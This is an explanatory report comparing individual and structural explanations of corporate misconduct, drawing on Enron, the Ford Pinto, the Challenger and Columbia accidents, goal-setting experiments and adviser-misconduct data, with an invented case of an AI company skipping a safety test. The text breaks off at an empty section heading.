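# Individual and structural explanations of corporate misconduct, and whether new leaders, ethics codes and ethics training change behaviour

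## What do the agency and structural theories of corporate misconduct claim?

Corporate misconduct is conduct in or by an organisation that breaks a law, a binding rule or a widely held ethical standard. Examples include accounting fraud, bribery, price fixing, theft by employees and the sale of a product whose makers know it to be dangerous. Criminologists, sociologists, economists and management scholars have debated its causes since the mid-twentieth century, and most of their explanations lean towards one of two theories. The agency theory attributes misconduct to the choices and character of the individuals who commit it. The structural theory attributes it to the organisation's leadership, membership, structure and culture, and implies that different people in the same posts would tend to act the same way. A company has to choose between these theories, knowingly or not, when it decides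 after a scandal whether to change its people or the arrangements they work under.

### Whose wrongdoing, and for whose benefit

Scholars disagree about what counts as corporate misconduct. Donald Palmer, an American professor of organisational behaviour, defines wrongdoing as any behaviour that the people responsible for policing it label wrongful, according to Misangyi's (2014) review of Palmer's book *Normal Organizational Wrongdoing* (2012). Researchers can apply this definition fairly easily by looking up what regulators and courts have condemned. But what counts as wrongdoing can then change, as when the Celler–Kefauver Act of 1950 suddenly made a common kind of American corporate acquisition illegal. Palmer also concedes that his definition misses conduct that most people would call wrong but no authority has yet labelled. A definition that mentions ethical standards covers those cases,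 but leads to more argument about what the standards are.

Misconduct also differs in who gains from it. An accountant who embezzles steals from her employer, while a sales director who fixes prices with a competitor breaks the law on his employer's behalf, even if he collects a bonus for it. Pinto, Leana and Pil, in *Corrupt Organizations or Organizations of Corrupt Individuals?* (2008), classify corruption by who receives the direct and primary benefit. They use the term "organization of corrupt individuals" when a large share of the staff act corruptly for themselves, and "corrupt organization" when a group acts together for the organisation's benefit, usually with senior managers involved. The difference matters for controls because a company has a much stronger reason to prevent theft from itself than to stop a profitable cartel.

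The agency theory and the structural theory can each apply to both embezzlement and price fixing. In an example from Pinto and colleagues, a company gives every manager of a certain grade an expense account and barely checks the claims. Many of those managers may start to abuse it in the same way without discussing it with one another. Each of them gains personally and the company is the victim, but the cause lies in how the job is set up, as the structural theory claims. A cartel might depend on one unusually unscrupulous director, which would fit the agency theory.

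### The swap test

Companies often replace one person in a post with another, which provides a rough test of the two theories. If the agency theory is right, the conduct changes with the person. For example, an honest successor stops paying bribes, and the dismissed predecessor pays them at his next employer too. If the structural theory is right, the successor tends to repeat what the predecessor did, and the predecessor behaves much like his new colleagues if he moves to a better-run firm.

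Pinto and colleagues include a version of this test in their account of how to recognise an organisation of corrupt individuals. They argue that even if the company fires everyone involved, the corruption will probably return unless someone finds and corrects the internal processes that let it spread. Their paper is theoretical, so this is a prediction rather than a finding.

Real replacements are harder to interpret than the test suggests. The new person usually comes through the same hiring process as the old one, and a process that favours ruthless people will supply another ruthless person. The conduct then repeats even though character is a large part of the cause. The structural theory can therefore accept that character matters, because it treats the supply of characters as something the organisation controls. A fair test would take the replacement from outside the usual pool. Improvements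 are also hard to attribute, since a new manager who arrives after a scandal often comes with new rules and a watchful regulator, and either could be the cause.

Neither theory settles who deserves blame. The swap test concerns whether a different manager would have done the same thing, and even if so, the original manager still did it. Roszkowska and Melé (2021), in *Organizational Factors in the Individual Ethical Behaviour*, insist that organisational pressures leave individual conscience and responsibility intact. Palmer worried that readers would take his book as a defence of wrongdoers, so he closed it with a chapter of remedies.

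### Leadership, membership, structure and culture

**Leadership** appears in both theories, which often causes confusion. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, illustrates both. Roszkowska and Melé describe its chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, as a dominant and arrogant leader who did not listen to other people's views. This account of his character belongs to the agency theory. They also report that he supervised both the internal and the external audit, so anyone who raised a concern about the accounts met with rejection. This arrangement fits the structural theory, because the auditors would have answered to any chief executive in the same position, although a more modest one might have listened more.

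**Membership** covers whom an organisation hires, keeps, promotes and loses. John Gutfreund, who ran the Wall Street firm Salomon Brothers before its fraud scandal of the early 1990s, liked to select ambitious, aggressive young people and gave them a chance of success that other firms could not match. His grounds for dismissing people were vague, and so were the standards that staff believed they had to meet. After enough years of such a policy, the whole staff has a certain temperament, and no single hire explains what the firm has become.

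**Structure** is the formal arrangement of decision rights, reporting lines, targets, rewards and controls. Palmer's *Why is wrongdoing in and by organizations so common?* uses the Ford Motor Company in the 1970s as an example. Lee Iacocca, the executive behind Ford's small car, the Pinto, set a "rule of 2000", under which the car should weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000 to make. Tests before production showed that the car tended to catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind at fairly low speed. Engineers knew of cheap remedies, including a rubber bladder inside the petrol tank for about $11, but left them out because they threatened the cost limit. Nobody in this account wanted the cars to catch fire. The rule was a sensible way to design a product for its market, and it would have put the same pressure on any other team of engineers.

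Palmer's other example is milder and perhaps more instructive, because each arrangement involved looks harmless alone. Bloomberg, the financial data company, required its employees, including journalists, to contact a client once a quarter and ask how to serve that client better. It had also trained the journalists to use the terminals it leased to clients. One reporter opened such a call by mentioning how the client had recently used his terminal, information that was private under the contract.

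**Culture** means the shared norms and habits that tell members what is normal, regardless of the written rules. Enron's management preached integrity, respect, communication and excellence, but according to Roszkowska and Melé, its top executives in practice promoted greed, ruthlessness and the pursuit of targets regardless of the consequences. A new recruit would have learned these norms from colleagues within weeks. Pinto and colleagues quote a convicted price fixer who told researchers in the 1970s that his ethics had been in line with those of his company and, for a long time, of his industry.

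The four elements overlap. For example, leaders set the targets, which influence whom the company promotes. Roszkowska and Melé sort much the same influences into seven groups, two of which go beyond the four elements to cover competitive pressure and forces outside the company. Misangyi similarly argues that Palmer's book neglects the larger institutions that shape what people in organisations take for granted. The objection is fair, and the swap test can accommodate it if one asks whether a different company, in the same market and under the same regulator, would have done the same. If so, even a thorough reform of the one company may not last long.

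### The other meaning of "agency"

In the agency theory of misconduct, "agency" means a person's capacity to choose, including the capacity to choose badly. The word has a different meaning in economics. In principal-agent theory, which Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out in a 1976 paper on the firm, an agent is someone who does work on another's behalf. Shareholders are principals, and the managers who run the company for them are agents. Their interests diverge, and the theory is about how to align them through monitoring and incentives.

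*Organizational Architecture, Ethical Culture, and Perceived Unethical Behavior Towards Customers* (Zaal, Jeurissen and Groenland, 2019) describes how later economists turned this into a scheme for designing firms. A firm's "organisational architecture" consists of who holds which decision rights, how the firm evaluates performance, and how it rewards people. Some of those economists also offer the scheme as a theory of business ethics, because they believe the right architecture removes the incentive to behave badly.

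All three parts are structural. Because principal-agent theory assumes that everyone pursues their own interests, it can explain why one manager cheats and another does not only by a difference in their incentives or opportunities. If a new manager is given a bonus that depends on sales and not on complaints, the theory predicts the same mis-selling as before. By the swap test, principal-agent theory is therefore a structural theory, despite its name. It is also narrow, with little room for culture, which Zaal and colleagues treat as a separate, informal influence that works through the norms people absorb from those around them.

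### How the contrast developed

The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland, known for his 1949 book on white-collar crime, wanted criminologists to study the offences that respectable people commit in the course of their work. He still focused on a type of offender, but later criminologists moved the emphasis to the organisation. Pearce and Tombs, for instance, define corporate crime as illegal acts that follow a legitimate organisation's goals, procedures or cultural norms and are meant to benefit it.

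Management scholars then studied persons and settings in one experiment. In *Bad Apples in Bad Barrels*, Treviño and Youngblood (1990) used an in-basket exercise, in which each participant works through a manager's correspondence and decides what to do. To vary the setting, or "barrel", they told some participants about rewards that other people had received for their conduct, some about punishments, and a control group about neither. They also examined two traits of the participants, or "apples", namely how advanced their moral reasoning was and how far they believed that outcomes depend on one's own actions. According to Roszkowska and Melé's summary, both traits influenced decisions directly, while rewards worked more indirectly. The title is still shorthand for the whole debate, though using it to mean "apples or barrels" is slightly inaccurate because the paper tested a model with both.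 Ashkanasy, Windsor and Treviño (2006), in *Bad Apples in Bad Barrels Revisited*, tested how personal traits interact with the rewards and punishments that people expect from their organisation. A meta-analysis, *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), pooled the evidence on the sources of unethical decisions at work.

Pinto and colleagues extended the question from single decisions to whole organisations, and political theorists independently drew a similar distinction. In *Two Concepts of Corruption*, Thompson (2013) distinguishes individual corruption, which typically consists of isolated acts with limited effects, from institutional corruption, which is part of an organisation's routines and usually does more damage. He argues that institutional corruption attracts less attention because the people involved look like respectable officials doing their jobs, and often are, and because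 it is easier, both in law and in public opinion, to condemn someone with a corrupt motive.

Palmer's 2012 book takes the most structural view. Social Science Space's *Karl Weick on Organizational Wrongdoing* (2013) quotes his conclusion that even the most ethical and law-abiding people run a significant risk of becoming entangled in wrongdoing once they work in an organisation. But Palmer divides explanations differently from this report. In his "dominant" approach, people deliberate alone and come to want the wrongful act. In his "alternative" approach, they may become involved gradually, influenced by those around them, without ever wanting it. Palmer puts incentives and culture largely under the dominant approach because people can respond deliberately to a bonus or a norm. This report classes both as structural because they remain when the person leaves.

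Misconduct can be common among large companies even if very few of their employees commit it, so one of Palmer's arguments deserves some caution. He reasons that misconduct would be less common if wrongdoers were rare and abnormal people. He cites a count by Ronald Clement, who followed the Fortune 100 companies of 1999 and found that 40 per cent had engaged in misconduct serious enough for the national media to report between 2000 and 2005. But suppose, to use invented figures, that only one employee in 100,000 would cause a scandal of that size in the period, and that each acts independently. A company of 50,000 people would then have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one scandal (1 − e^−0.5). Clement's count is therefore compatible with either theory. Telling them apart requires evidence on whether misconduct clusters in particular posts and continues after the people who hold them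 leave.

### An invented case: the skipped test

A hypothetical AI company has a frontier safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework requires the company to test whether a new model can help someone break into computer networks before launching it. The test takes two weeks, but a large customer expects the model on Monday. The head of product approves the launch without the test, and a journalist finds out.

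According to the agency theory, the head of product knew the rule but put the launch date first because she was reckless, ambitious or did not take the danger seriously. This diagnosis leads naturally to three remedies. The company can replace her with someone more careful, issue a code of ethics stating that safety comes before schedule, or send the product team to a seminar meant to help them recognise such choices and develop the character to make them well. Each remedy changes who makes the decision, what that person has read or how they think, but leaves everything else about the next launch the same.

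The structural theory starts with the job itself, so an investigator who follows it asks what conditions the next head of product will inherit.

| Element | What the investigator might find | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | The same executive sets the launch date and can waive the test | Give the power of waiver to someone who does not own the date |
| Membership | Two evaluators who objected to earlier launches have left, and nobody has replaced them | Fill the posts, and find out why the two left |
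| Structure | The executive's bonus depends on punctual launches, and the evaluation team reports to her | Take the date out of the bonus and move the team's reporting line |
| Culture | Staff call the test "the paperwork", and two earlier launches went out with it half finished | Hold back the next launch until the test is complete, and let everyone see it |

The two half-finished tests are an example of what sociologists call the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a departure from a standard because nothing bad has happened yet.

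The link between each theory and its remedies is loose. Appointing a new chief executive is a structural remedy if that person has a mandate to redraw the reporting lines. An ethics code changes structure if people who break it lose their bonuses, but does very little to structure if it isn't enforced. Writers also sometimes recommend remedies that don't follow from their own diagnosis. Ivey Business Journal's *The Myths of Unethical Behaviour* attributes most misconduct to situations and dependence on one's job rather than to greedy or deviant personalities. Yet it recommends ethics training and ethical leadership, as well as an independent ombudsman and enough personal savings to quit.

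Still, the agency diagnosis has a practical advantage, because a dismissal is quick and the public understands it. It also suits senior managers, who, as Pinto and colleagues note, often deny all knowledge when investigators arrive and try to make scapegoats of the employees who were directly involved. In the invented company, the board could announce the head of product's departure within a day, before anyone had looked at the bonus scheme that the board itself approved.

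The board could quickly check the company's records of earlier launches. If three different heads of product each cut the test short when a customer was waiting, the company has already changed the person twice without changing the behaviour, and the structural explanation is much stronger. But if her two predecessors, with the same bonus and powers, delayed their launches and ran the full test, the board has good reason to think the problem was the person it appointed.

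## How can an organisation produce misconduct when most of its members mean well?

When one manager after another makes the same bad decision in the same post, the structural theory has to explain how the post could lead decent people to make it. Researchers have described four mechanisms. People lie about targets they have narrowly missed. Groups slowly get used to a danger, while the division of work keeps those in charge from learning how serious it is. New staff pick up corrupt habits from existing staff. And a decision can involve so many people that none of them feels responsible for it.

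### Narrowly missed targets

Managers have good reason to set targets. In 1990 Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting, most of them about its benefits, and found strong evidence that specific, difficult goals raise performance. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether such goals also lead people to lie about their results.

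In one experiment, 154 undergraduates played seven rounds of a word game, with one minute in each round to make as many English words as they could from seven letters. The experimenters told some students only to do their best, gave others a goal of nine words a round, and gave the rest the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they reached it. Nine words was a hard goal, which only about a tenth of people in a pilot study had reached.

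The students then marked their own work using a Scrabble dictionary while the experimenters were out of the room. For each round, they ticked a box to show whether they had made nine valid words. Those playing for money paid themselves from an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills and returned the rest. Everyone put their words and their answer sheet into separate sealed boxes, so a false claim seemed impossible to trace. But each student had received a unique set of letters in a final round, which let the researchers match the two papers without learning whose they were.

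| Instructions | Students | Falsely claimed nine words at least once | False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 (15%) |
| Goal of nine words, no reward | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Goal of nine words, $2 a round | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 (48%) |

More students lied when they had a goal, and they lied most often when they were one word short of it. Among the students who lied, the number of rounds they lied about did not differ significantly between the three groups. The goals therefore seem to have led some people to lie who would otherwise have told the truth, rather than only leading a few habitual cheats to lie more. Careless marking doesn't explain the pattern, because careless students would also have missed some of their successes, and students with goals overclaimed significantly more often than they underclaimed.

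Any of the students who played for money could have pocketed the whole envelope, but only one took a dollar more than the answer sheet allowed. The others who took unearned money first wrote down a false claim to it. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that the lie helped these students justify the payment to themselves.

The evidence that targets increase lying is stronger for paid targets than for unpaid ones. The difference between the unpaid group and the students who simply did their best only just reached significance on a one-sided test (p = 0.048 for the share who lied), and a two-sided test would have missed the usual 5 per cent threshold. The paid and unpaid groups didn't differ significantly, but that is weak evidence that a target without pay is enough. Even in the paid group, about 70 per cent never lied. The setting was also unusually private. Schweitzer and colleagues compare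 it to a consultant reporting her own hours, and they accept that targets may not increase lying much where other people can see the work.

Several scandals look like the experiment on a larger scale. In the early 1990s the American retailer Sears set difficult goals for the advisers in its car-repair shops, and Californian regulators found that the shops had made unnecessary repairs 90 per cent of the time. The chairman, Edward Brennan, admitted that the way Sears set goals had created an environment in which mistakes occurred. The W. P. Carey School of Business's *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016) reports that leaders at the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to American veterans, responded to an aggressive waiting-list goal by creating a fake list that met it. Wells Fargo, an American bank, later had a scandal over sales targets.

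These cases are well known because they ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often targets lead to fraud. Still, *Goals Gone Wild*, by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, argues that management scholars have overstated the benefits of goal setting and neglected the harm. The harm may also build up when one hard goal follows another. In a 2014 experiment on consecutive goals by David Welsh and Lisa Ordóñez, motivation and effort rose at first, but according to the W. P. Carey School of Business, people who pursue a difficult goal often end up drained and find it harder to control themselves.

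### How NASA got used to a danger

NASA, the American space agency, was also under pressure to meet targets, which set how often the space shuttle should fly. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the rocket boosters, past the rubber O-ring that should have sealed it.

Engineers at NASA and at Morton-Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known about trouble with the O-rings for years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *System Effects* how they came to accept it. The design allowed for no erosion of the rings, yet hot gas eroded one on the shuttle's second flight. The engineers analysed the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and the flights continued. When erosion happened again, they could cite the earlier flight as evidence that this much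 damage was safe. Slightly worse damage then seemed a small step beyond what they had already accepted. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), part of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's official inquiry into a later shuttle accident, compares NASA's growing body of accepted experience to an elastic waistband.

This is the normalisation of deviance, as with the half-finished tests at the invented AI company. The warnings were hard to interpret. After a ring was damaged, the next flight often had little or no damage, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. Once damage became common, its regularity also reassured them, because the boosters were behaving as they had predicted. In January 1985, after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past a first ring and reached the backup. Engineers realised that they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but nobody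 treated this as urgent because such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. NASA did halt flights for dangers it recognised, such as a cracked fuel duct.

People further up the organisation were poorly placed to notice the trend. Every launch went through a four-level Flight Readiness Review, which was open to all and designed to challenge the engineers' assessments. But the senior people at the review relied on the project's own engineers for the analysis, and each level passed a shorter version to the next. NASA's internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were meant to check, and they could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected only occasionally.

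Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation divides up work and information keeps the people responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is. It differs from a cover-up. She reports that everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings and their history, but no good reason to think them dangerous reached the top.

On the evening before the launch, the forecast was for colder weather than at any previous shuttle launch, and Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay. Thirty-four people in three places discussed it by telephone for two and a half hours. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, repeatedly challenged the engineers' analysis. They had proposed a minimum launch temperature of 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and he asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineers had no figures linking cold to damage,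 because nobody had run the tests. Normally they had to prove that a launch was safe, but that night NASA in effect required them to prove that it was unsafe.

Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. A senior vice-president told them to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats, and they voted to launch without giving the engineers a vote. When they rejoined the call, a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. Engineers who still objected to the launch later testified that they had felt intimidated by the managers' authority and were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide. No safety representative took part, because nobody had thought to call one.

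### What NASA changed, and what came back

A presidential commission under William Rogers blamed the faulty joint and a series of management failures. NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster and reorganising itself before it flew the shuttle again. The managers responsible for the launch decision moved to other posts or took early retirement, and three of the main space centres got new directors. NASA also moved control of the shuttle programme to its headquarters, brought astronauts into management and began to record every anomaly so that staff could follow trends. It set up a safety office at headquarters but did not give it the direct authority over all safety work that the commission had recommended. Each centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director.

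The shuttle then flew 87 missions without a major accident, but over the decade before 2003 the programme's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power. NASA cut its safety staff and passed more of their work to contractors. It also tied the launch schedule to the construction of the International Space Station, so any delay to a shuttle also delayed the station. Vaughan points out that the Rogers Commission had hardly touched on the White House and congressional decisions that created these pressures. Most of its findings concerned the judgement of individual managers, and NASA largely acted on them.

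Meanwhile, engineers had also got used to insulating foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft, which had been happening since the first flight in 1981. The design did not allow for this either. But NASA had always expected to replace some heat-resistant tiles after each flight, so its staff regarded the foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower classification than earlier losses of foam from the same place and postponed the deadline for a remedy until after Columbia's next mission.

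On that mission, foam struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after launch. This time engineers at several centres began investigating without waiting for instructions, and some of them asked the Department of Defense for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Shuttle managers cancelled the request and apologised to the Department for the engineers' going outside proper channels. They told a team of engineers that it had to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, which was difficult without seeing the wing.

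The team had to rely on a computer model, which Boeing's engineers applied to an impact 400 times outside its valid range. Its members said that the results were incomplete and uncertain, but another manager left out this warning when summarising their work aloud for the mission's management team. Linda Ham, who chaired that team, believed that foam was a maintenance issue. She was also due to manage launch preparations for the next mission and was anxious not to delay it. When she asked whether anyone else had anything to say, the engineers kept quiet, much as Thiokol's had in 1986. On 1 February 2003, hot air entered the damaged wing and Columbia broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven astronauts.

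In the summary of *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave the organisational causes of the accident as much weight as the physical one. It found that schedule pressure, a silent safety staff and too little concern about unexpected behaviour had all returned by the eve of the accident. The Board also warned that many investigators identify the part that broke and the person who made a mistake, then recommend fixing the part and replacing or retraining the person. People then believe that they have solved the problem, which the Board considered another mistake. In a note, it added that changing personnel has great symbolic value but leaves the organisation's problems unresolved.

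Two NASA administrators found this difficult to accept. They had noticed a similarity in personality between two engineers, one from each accident, who had tried hard to prevent the disaster but backed off when managers opposed them. After Vaughan explained at headquarters what the findings meant for the agency's culture, the administrators asked her why replacing these people was not the solution.

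The Challenger and Columbia accidents come closer than most scandals to a swap test, in which different people face a similar decision in the same organisation. By 2003 other people held the important posts at NASA. The discussions also differed. In 1986 a fixed group talked for one evening under the strict conventions of a launch review, while in 2003 a loose network of engineers exchanged emails and held meetings over many days. Yet the engineers failed to persuade the managers in much the same way both times. This is good evidence that the managers of 1986 were not the whole problem.

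But it isn't independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she had published a book on Challenger in 1996, worked on the Board's staff and wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents. She also acknowledges that, in hindsight, people tend to notice the accident NASA's reforms failed to prevent and overlook any that they did prevent. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight and Columbia on the 88th flight after that. The reforms may well have made the shuttle safer, but one accident in each period is too little evidence to tell.

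### From accidents to misconduct

Challenger and Columbia were safety failures much more than deliberate misconduct. NASA did tolerate departures from its own design requirements, and the Board found that an informal chain of command had operated outside the agency's rules before Columbia was lost. But neither Vaughan nor the Board describes anyone who expected the crew to die and launched anyway. Most of those involved thought they had done what safety required by following the procedures. In a fraud, at least some people usually know they are doing wrong and hide it. This deliberate concealment matters much more in fraud than it did at NASA, and an investigator who looked only for structural secrecy would miss it.

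Two parts of the explanation do carry over. A small exception that causes no trouble becomes a precedent for a larger one, as when an accountant counts one late sale in the wrong quarter and finds it easier to move ten the next time. Senior people who see only summaries may also approve the accounts in good faith, just as NASA's administrators approved launches. Vaughan suggests that Enron's fraud and the abuse of prisoners by American soldiers in Iraq also developed step by step, but she mentions them only in passing, without analysing them.

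### "Structures do not act, people do"

A common objection to structural explanations is that only people make decisions. Thiokol's managers, for example, voted in favour of launching the shuttle and could have voted against it.

In *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins answers with the example of a government that permits a new coal mine. One of the officials who carries out the decision is entirely opposed to the mine and secretly campaigns against it at weekends. Her beliefs would lead us to expect the opposite of what she does at work, so to explain her conduct we have to mention the state's decision and her official post. The state could also have permitted the mine through different people, keen or reluctant, or by a different route, such as new legislation instead of a court ruling.

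Collins links this to theories that define a cause by what would have happened in other circumstances. If the outcome would stay the same with different individuals, but would change if the organisation held different beliefs or made decisions differently, then the organisation is part of the explanation. The swap test uses the same reasoning.

Collins argues that organisations are real agents and that their members are material parts of them, as an engine is part of a motorcycle. The structural theory does not need this claim. Some philosophers reject such views, but they can still accept that a person's position helps to explain what they do. A staircase is not an agent, yet bad lighting on it can explain why visitors keep falling. But if most vice-presidents in the same position would have backed the engineers, then the character of the one who spoke about hats was a large part of the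 cause. The shuttle's history makes this unlikely but cannot rule it out for that evening.

### How corruption becomes routine

NASA's engineers came to believe that flying with damaged O-rings was safe. People who pay bribes or falsify accounts usually can't think of their conduct as innocent in quite the same way, so they need another way to get used to it. *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (Ashforth and Anand, 2003) describes three processes that do this. In institutionalisation, a corrupt act becomes part of the organisation's routines. In rationalisation, people develop self-serving justifications for it. In socialisation, newcomers learn to see it as acceptable or even desirable.

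In a hypothetical case, a shipping manager pays a customs officer to release a late cargo. It works, so she does it again, and the accounts department creates a payment code for "port facilitation". By the following year the practice has been institutionalised, with a sum in the budget and a clerk who makes the payments without anyone making a new decision. The staff also rationalise the payments by telling one another that every competitor pays, that customs officers earn too little to live on and that the customers need their goods.

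A new clerk then picks up the practice through socialisation. In his first week, colleagues he likes teach him the payment code along with the photocopier and the holiday forms. If he asks about the code, they give him the usual reasons, and he can see that it doesn't bother them. He may start with a small payment that someone senior has already approved. A year later he is teaching the next clerk.

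Each process makes the others easier. An official budget makes the excuses more believable, and the excuses make the practice easier to teach. Staff who have learned it can keep the payments going after the manager who started them has left. The company may have a strict policy against bribery the whole time. Scholars call this kind of gap between policy and practice decoupling.

The model would explain what puzzled its creators about the accounting scandals at Enron, the American telecommunications company WorldCom and the Italian food group Parmalat. *Business as usual*, a related article, describes most of these frauds as involving the knowing cooperation of many employees who were caring parents, gave to charity and were respected in their communities. In the University of Arkansas's *Business As Usual*, Vikas Anand says that in most such cases the behaviour "creeps up on people" who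 did not set out to be corrupt. The students in the word game did something similar on a small scale when they wrote down a false claim before taking the money.

Ashforth and Anand propose a theoretical model but do not test it, and some dishonest firms were never honest. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a company whose employees accepted lying as an intrinsic part of their work. Lying had been central to the company's commercial success since its foundation, so its staff could not have drifted away from an earlier, more honest way of working, and only newcomers had to change. Jenkins and Delbridge adapted Ashforth and Anand's model to the case and concluded that this kind of deception requires the model's three processes to fit together more closely than studies of corruption had suggested.

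### Many hands

The bribery in the shipping company is also split into several small jobs. A clerk enters a code, an accountant checks the total, and a director signs a budget in which the payments are one line among hundreds. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is difficult to find anyone responsible for the whole of it.

Shared responsibility can help cause harm as well as make it harder to assign blame afterwards. NASA's launch reviews required signatures from all the responsible parties, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this kind of consensus in effect made no one accountable. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol gave way and recommended launching, partly because it depended on NASA as a customer and did not want to be responsible for a delay. NASA's engineers then accepted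 the new recommendation out of respect for Thiokol's expertise, so people in each organisation could tell themselves that they had relied on the other.

Collins explains why individuals bear less blame in large organisations. Because members divide the work, none of them knows everything the others are doing. In a hierarchy, a junior employee may have good reason to trust the rules and obey instructions that turn out to be wrong. There may be no single author of the rules to blame, because committees, predecessors and outside regulators may each have written a part. Senior managers also have less control than their titles suggest. Collins cites the political scientist Anthony Downs's "law" that the more superiors try to control their subordinates, the harder the subordinates try to evade that control. The wrong an organisation does can therefore be greater than the combined faults of its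 members.

A public inquiry into Australia's banks, which delivered its final report in 2019, faced this problem. The banks had charged fees to customers who had died, among many other abuses. The inquiry held that the companies themselves were culpable and criticised their culture of dishonesty and greed, but it only raised the question of whether prosecutors should pursue the institutions more and individual advisers less. Under Australian criminal law, a court can generally convict a company only if some employee, agent or officer has committed an offence. The law contains a provision on corporate culture, but prosecutors have rarely used it.

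Collins accepts that a person's place in an organisation can reduce their guilt, but only to the extent that it gave them a good reason for what they did. On this view, pressure from above and scattered knowledge do not excuse everyone involved. A clerk who processes a payment without any sign that it is a bribe has a good reason, but an adviser who forges a customer's signature does not, even if he is under pressure to meet a sales target. Collins distinguishes between members who enact a wrong, those who endorse it and those who are involved through an omission, and argues that those more deeply involved should bear more of the burden of putting it right. Members who had no part in the wrong may still owe something if they benefited from it.

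The goal-setting experiment also supports the conclusion that people who lied remain responsible even when we can explain why lying became more common. Students with a paid target lied more often than students without one, which suggests that the target encouraged lying. But most students with the target told the truth, so those who lied could have told the truth too.

A structural explanation can also show that more people deserve blame. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders responsible for the budgets and schedules under which the engineers worked. An inquiry that stopped at Linda Ham would have missed this. But blame could then spread across hundreds of legislators over many years, creating another case of many hands. An investigator can guard against this by asking what each person knew and what they had the power to stop. Before the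 Challenger launch, Mulloy and Thiokol's managers had heard the engineers' objections and could have waited for warmer weather.

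## How much misconduct comes from individuals and how much from their setting?

To estimate how much individual character matters, researchers have to count people who behaved well in bad settings and people who behaved badly in good ones, as well as study famous scandals. Some of the best data come from the United States, where a public register lists complaints against individual financial advisers. Advisers who have offended before are several times as likely as others to commit a new offence. Advisers also become somewhat more likely to offend when a merger puts them in the same office as colleagues with a record. Yet most advisers who offend over any period of a few years have no recent record, so dismissing known offenders removes only part of a firm's problem.

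### Detected, admitted and hidden misconduct

Official records contain only the misconduct that somebody noticed and reported. American firms must pass written complaints about their financial advisers to a regulator, and *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) uses more than 26,000 substantiated complaints from 1999 to 2011. Clients most often accused advisers of recommending unsuitable investments, trading without permission, trading too often to earn commission, or misstating important facts. Some complaints rest on negligence, so a complaint on record doesn't prove that the adviser meant to cheat anyone.

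These gaps distort comparisons most when they are larger in some places than in others. A firm that reviews every trade will discover more misconduct than a firm that reviews none, so it may look worse. Similarly, once an adviser has a complaint on file, his supervisor may watch him more closely and catch a second offence that would have gone unnoticed in a colleague.

Surveys can uncover misconduct that nobody reported, but they depend on people admitting what they did. Asking employees what they have seen others do avoids some of this problem, though several may describe the same incident. Many researchers instead ask people what they intend to do, or what they would do in an imaginary case, but some people would act differently in a real one. A questionnaire on "unethical behaviour" may also cover anything from wasting the organisation's resources to violating human rights, so a firm with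 many small lapses can get a worse score than a firm with one enormous fraud.

People don't end up in firms at random, so even perfect counts of misconduct wouldn't show how much comes from individuals and how much from firms. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that firms that hire advisers with a record of misconduct also have more misconduct in their own past. They call this "matching on misconduct". When such an adviser offends again, the reason may be the adviser's character or the firm, and we can't determine which from a simple comparison between firms.

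### Why the shares can exceed 100 per cent

The percentages of misconduct due to individuals and to their setting often don't add up to 100. The invented figures below give the number of incidents a year for every 100 advisers of each kind.

| | Well-run firm | Badly run firm |
|---|---|---|
| Careful advisers | 1 | 2 |
| Reckless advisers | 3 | 10 |

Reckless advisers in the badly run firm cause nine more incidents than careful advisers in the well-run firm. The badly run firm would prevent eight of these nine by replacing its reckless advisers with careful ones, or seven by keeping them and improving how it is run. So 89 per cent of the extra misconduct depends on the individuals and 78 per cent depends on the setting. Both figures are correct because most of the extra incidents happen only when reckless advisers work in a badly run firm.

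The answer also depends on who is in the study. If everyone studied works at one firm under the same bonus scheme, the scheme can't explain why one employee cheats and another doesn't, even if it has doubled everyone's cheating. Personal traits will seem to explain nearly all the differences. Researchers who compare many firms with similar staff will tend to find the opposite. For a company deciding what to do, it is more useful to ask how much misconduct would fall if it changed one thing and left the rest alone.

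### Personal traits and the moral issue

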